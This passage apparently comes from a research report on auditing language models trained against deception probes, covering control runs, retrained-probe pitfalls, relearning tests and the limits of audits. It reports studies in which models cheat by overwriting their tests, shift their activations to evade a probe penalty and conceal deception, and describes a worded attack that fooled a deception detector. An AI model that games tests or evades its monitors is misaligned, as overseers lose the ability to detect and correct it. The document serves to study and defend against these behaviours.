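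The original probe could be failing because the trained model words its lies differently or because its activations have changed. Wong, Engels and Nanda separate these causes by running the trained model's answers through the original model and applying the same probe there. Suppose the probe catches 20 of 250 deceptive answers from the trained model's activations, and 200, including those 20, from the original model's. The wording can then explain at most 50 of the 230 misses. The probe misses the other 180 because the trained model represents the same text differently.

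In the runs where Wong, Engels and Nanda used a probe to penalise cheating, the model first exploited the probe's existing weaknesses. Its activations shifted away from the probe only after cheating had become common. A developer who checked only the finished model would see the changed activations and could miss how the evasion began.

### The control run that separates hiding from drift

The changed activations in the example could come from hiding or from drift, and the developer cannot tell which from the audit alone. The developer also needs a control run with the same starting model, prompts, task reward and number of updates, but without the monitor's score. The control model may deceive more often because nothing penalises it, so the developer should compare the original probe's true positive rate in the two runs, not the share of answers it flags.

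If the original probe catches 85% of the control model's deceptive answers, ordinary training explains the fall from 94% to 85%, and the monitor's influence probably explains most of the further fall to 8%. If the probe catches only 10% of them, drift from ordinary training is enough to explain the failure.

This comparison is imperfect because the monitored model's behaviour changed in ways that the control model's did not, and learning to behave differently can itself change the activations. Researchers can reduce this problem by training a second control model with a penalty for deception based on reviewers' verdicts, reversing some verdicts at random to match the probe's original accuracy. As with the simulated monitors that Wong, Engels and Nanda used, the errors have no pattern for the model to exploit, and the penalty does not depend on activations. If the original probe still works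 after this training but fails after training that uses it as the penalty, the best explanation is that the model adapted to the probe.

The second control requires judging every answer the model gives in training, so it is practical mainly where a program can do the judging. Both controls need to be run several times, because the order of the training data can affect whether activations move away from a probe. Wong, Engels and Nanda trained ten models in each setting. They also trained models on a version of the task with the loophole removed, to show how well a model could do without cheating.

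Whatever the control run shows, the original probe is no longer reliable on this model, but the result matters for the next training run. If drift caused the failure, fitting a new probe after training may be enough. If the penalty caused it, a new probe used in the same way will probably fail too.

### What a retrained probe measures

A retrained probe can mislead if its training labels have more than one meaning. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game in which a model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the answer the game calls for are the same with an ally and opposite with a rival, so a probe trained only on ally cases could be detecting either.

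Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to the rival every time. A probe trained on ally cases then had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival cases, so it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. A probe trained on both kinds of cases scored 1.000 on the same activations, although it had about twice as many training examples. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model had hidden or lost the truth. The labelled examples used to retrain a probe should therefore include confirmed deceptive answers.

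Retraining a probe can create a difference between conditions that does not appear with a fixed probe. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B several versions of an instruction to deceive rivals, without changing the model's weights. For one version, a newly trained probe and a probe carried over from another version both identified the bit perfectly in ally cases. On the same set of rival cases, the new probe's AUROC was 0.080 and the carried-over probe's was 0.986. Jayabahu recommends reporting a fixed probe's results alongside those of retrained probes.

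A retrained probe can also find information that the model no longer uses. Fel and colleagues trained image classifiers to distinguish land birds from water birds on pictures in which the background always matched the bird. After ordinary training, accuracy was 51.6% on the worst combination of bird and background. Penalising the classifier's reliance on the background raised this to at least 93%. With some of these penalties, the original probe could still identify the background almost perfectly, although the classifier had largely stopped using the background to decide.

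Similarly, a deception probe might fire because a model recognises an opportunity to lie, even if the model then answers honestly. The retrained probe's 220 cases in the worked audit count as evidence of hidden deception only because reviewers had confirmed that those answers were deceptive.

To test whether a model uses the information a probe detects, a researcher can change the model's activations and see whether its answers change. Jayabahu pushed the activations of the model that always lied to rivals along the direction that identified the true bit perfectly. At the strengths tested, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. A stronger push had a much larger effect on another model, but it might only have favoured one answer over the other. A perfect probe score is therefore weak evidence of how much the information influences a model's answers.

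The opposite error is to conclude that a model has lost information because one probe fails to detect it. Fel and colleagues applied LEACE, which erases a concept so that linear classifiers cannot detect it, at one layer of a bird classifier. A new linear probe at that layer could barely identify the background (AUROC 0.59), but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers. A developer should try nonlinear probes and other layers before concluding that the information is gone.

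### Relearning as a test of removal

A model that has stopped deceiving may still be able to resume easily. Researchers face a similar problem in unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge such as how to make a bioweapon. They can fine-tune the model briefly and see whether the knowledge returns. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on why attacks and defences are harder to study in language models than in image classifiers, reviews several studies of unlearning. These studies show that a model's failure to produce information does not reliably prove that the information has gone from its weights.

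As another invented example, suppose monitored training reduces a model's rate of deceptive answers from 32% to 1%. A tester then fine-tunes the model on 20 deceptive answers about one topic and measures deception on other topics. If the rate rises to 30%, while a similar model that never had a habit of deceiving needs 500 examples to reach that rate, the monitored training probably suppressed the habit without removing its cause.

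A relearning test needs a comparison model, because a capable model may learn to lie from a few examples whatever its history. Removing deception also differs from removing a dangerous fact, because a model needs to understand lies to recognise them or write fiction. The developer wants to remove the tendency to deceive, but quick relearning may show only that the model still has the ability.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports a related test on models trained to be less harmful. The test removes the directions in a model's activations that lead it to refuse requests. This raised the harmfulness score of the standard Llama 3 8B from 0.09 to 0.76. In models trained against continuously updated probes, the score changed by between −0.03 and +0.07, so this method did little to undo the reduction in harmfulness. But those models almost never refused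 explicitly even before the test, so it removed a mechanism they hardly used. Fine-tuning them on harmful answers would have been a more direct test.

Fine-tuning can also bring out behaviour that a model conceals. The method in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* worked on all seven of the models with planted behaviour that had passed its screening. It might therefore be useful for auditing monitored models, although planted behaviour may be easier to bring out than behaviour that a model has learned to hide from a probe.

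### Why audits of language models prove less

Rando and colleagues point out that attacks on language models usually have no limit like the ε used for images, since any input might lead to a harmful answer, and that people disagree about which answers are harmful. An audit that finds no deception therefore covers only the kinds of prompts the auditors tried.

The worst-case input is also harder to find for language models than for image classifiers. Text consists of separate tokens, so an attacker cannot change it by small amounts, as they can with pixels, and gradients are less helpful. When Rando and colleagues wrote their paper, people still found stronger attacks than automated methods did.

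Cundy and Gleave show that a simple handwritten attack can fool their deception detector. The detector assigned a probability of deception above 0.9999 to a plain lie about a company's environmental record. Translating the lie into Russian reduced the score only to 0.9998. But when they wrote a version full of words common in truthful answers, such as "unfortunately", the score fell to 0.07.

Audits also depend on judges that make mistakes. Rando and colleagues warn that if a defence's filter resembles the language model that judges the results, the defence can score almost perfectly and still fail on the cases the judge gets wrong. The same problem arises for a monitored model if one language model labels both the probe's training data and the audit. Having people review a sample reduces the risk but does not remove it, because non-experts can also struggle to judge whether an answer is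 harmful.

Reliable labels are expensive. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to score answers during the first 300 steps of their training would have cost about $344,000. An audit needs far fewer labels than training, but the number grows as deception becomes rarer. Cundy and Gleave calculate that collecting 3,000 lies to train a detector takes 30,000 labelled answers if 10% of answers are lies, and 300,000 if 1% are. If training succeeds in making lies rarer, retraining the probe to check the result therefore costs more.

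Finally, a test is no longer independent once developers use it to choose between models. Suppose 20 trained models all deceive in 10% of their answers, and an auditor checks 100 answers from each. There is about a 70% chance that at least one model will appear to deceive in 5% or fewer. A developer who releases the model with the best result will probably underestimate its deception. A larger sample reduces this error, but not the risk that the chosen model did well because it evades the audit's monitor. To avoid this, the developer can set aside a final test that is not used to choose the model, and replace that test if its results lead to further training.

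Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers seeking scientific understanding study narrow, formally defined problems. The programming task in which a model can overwrite its tests comes close to such a problem, because a program can identify the cheating. On this task, researchers can measure a monitor's obscurity directly and repeat every control run. They would still have to find out whether the results hold for deception that no program can check.
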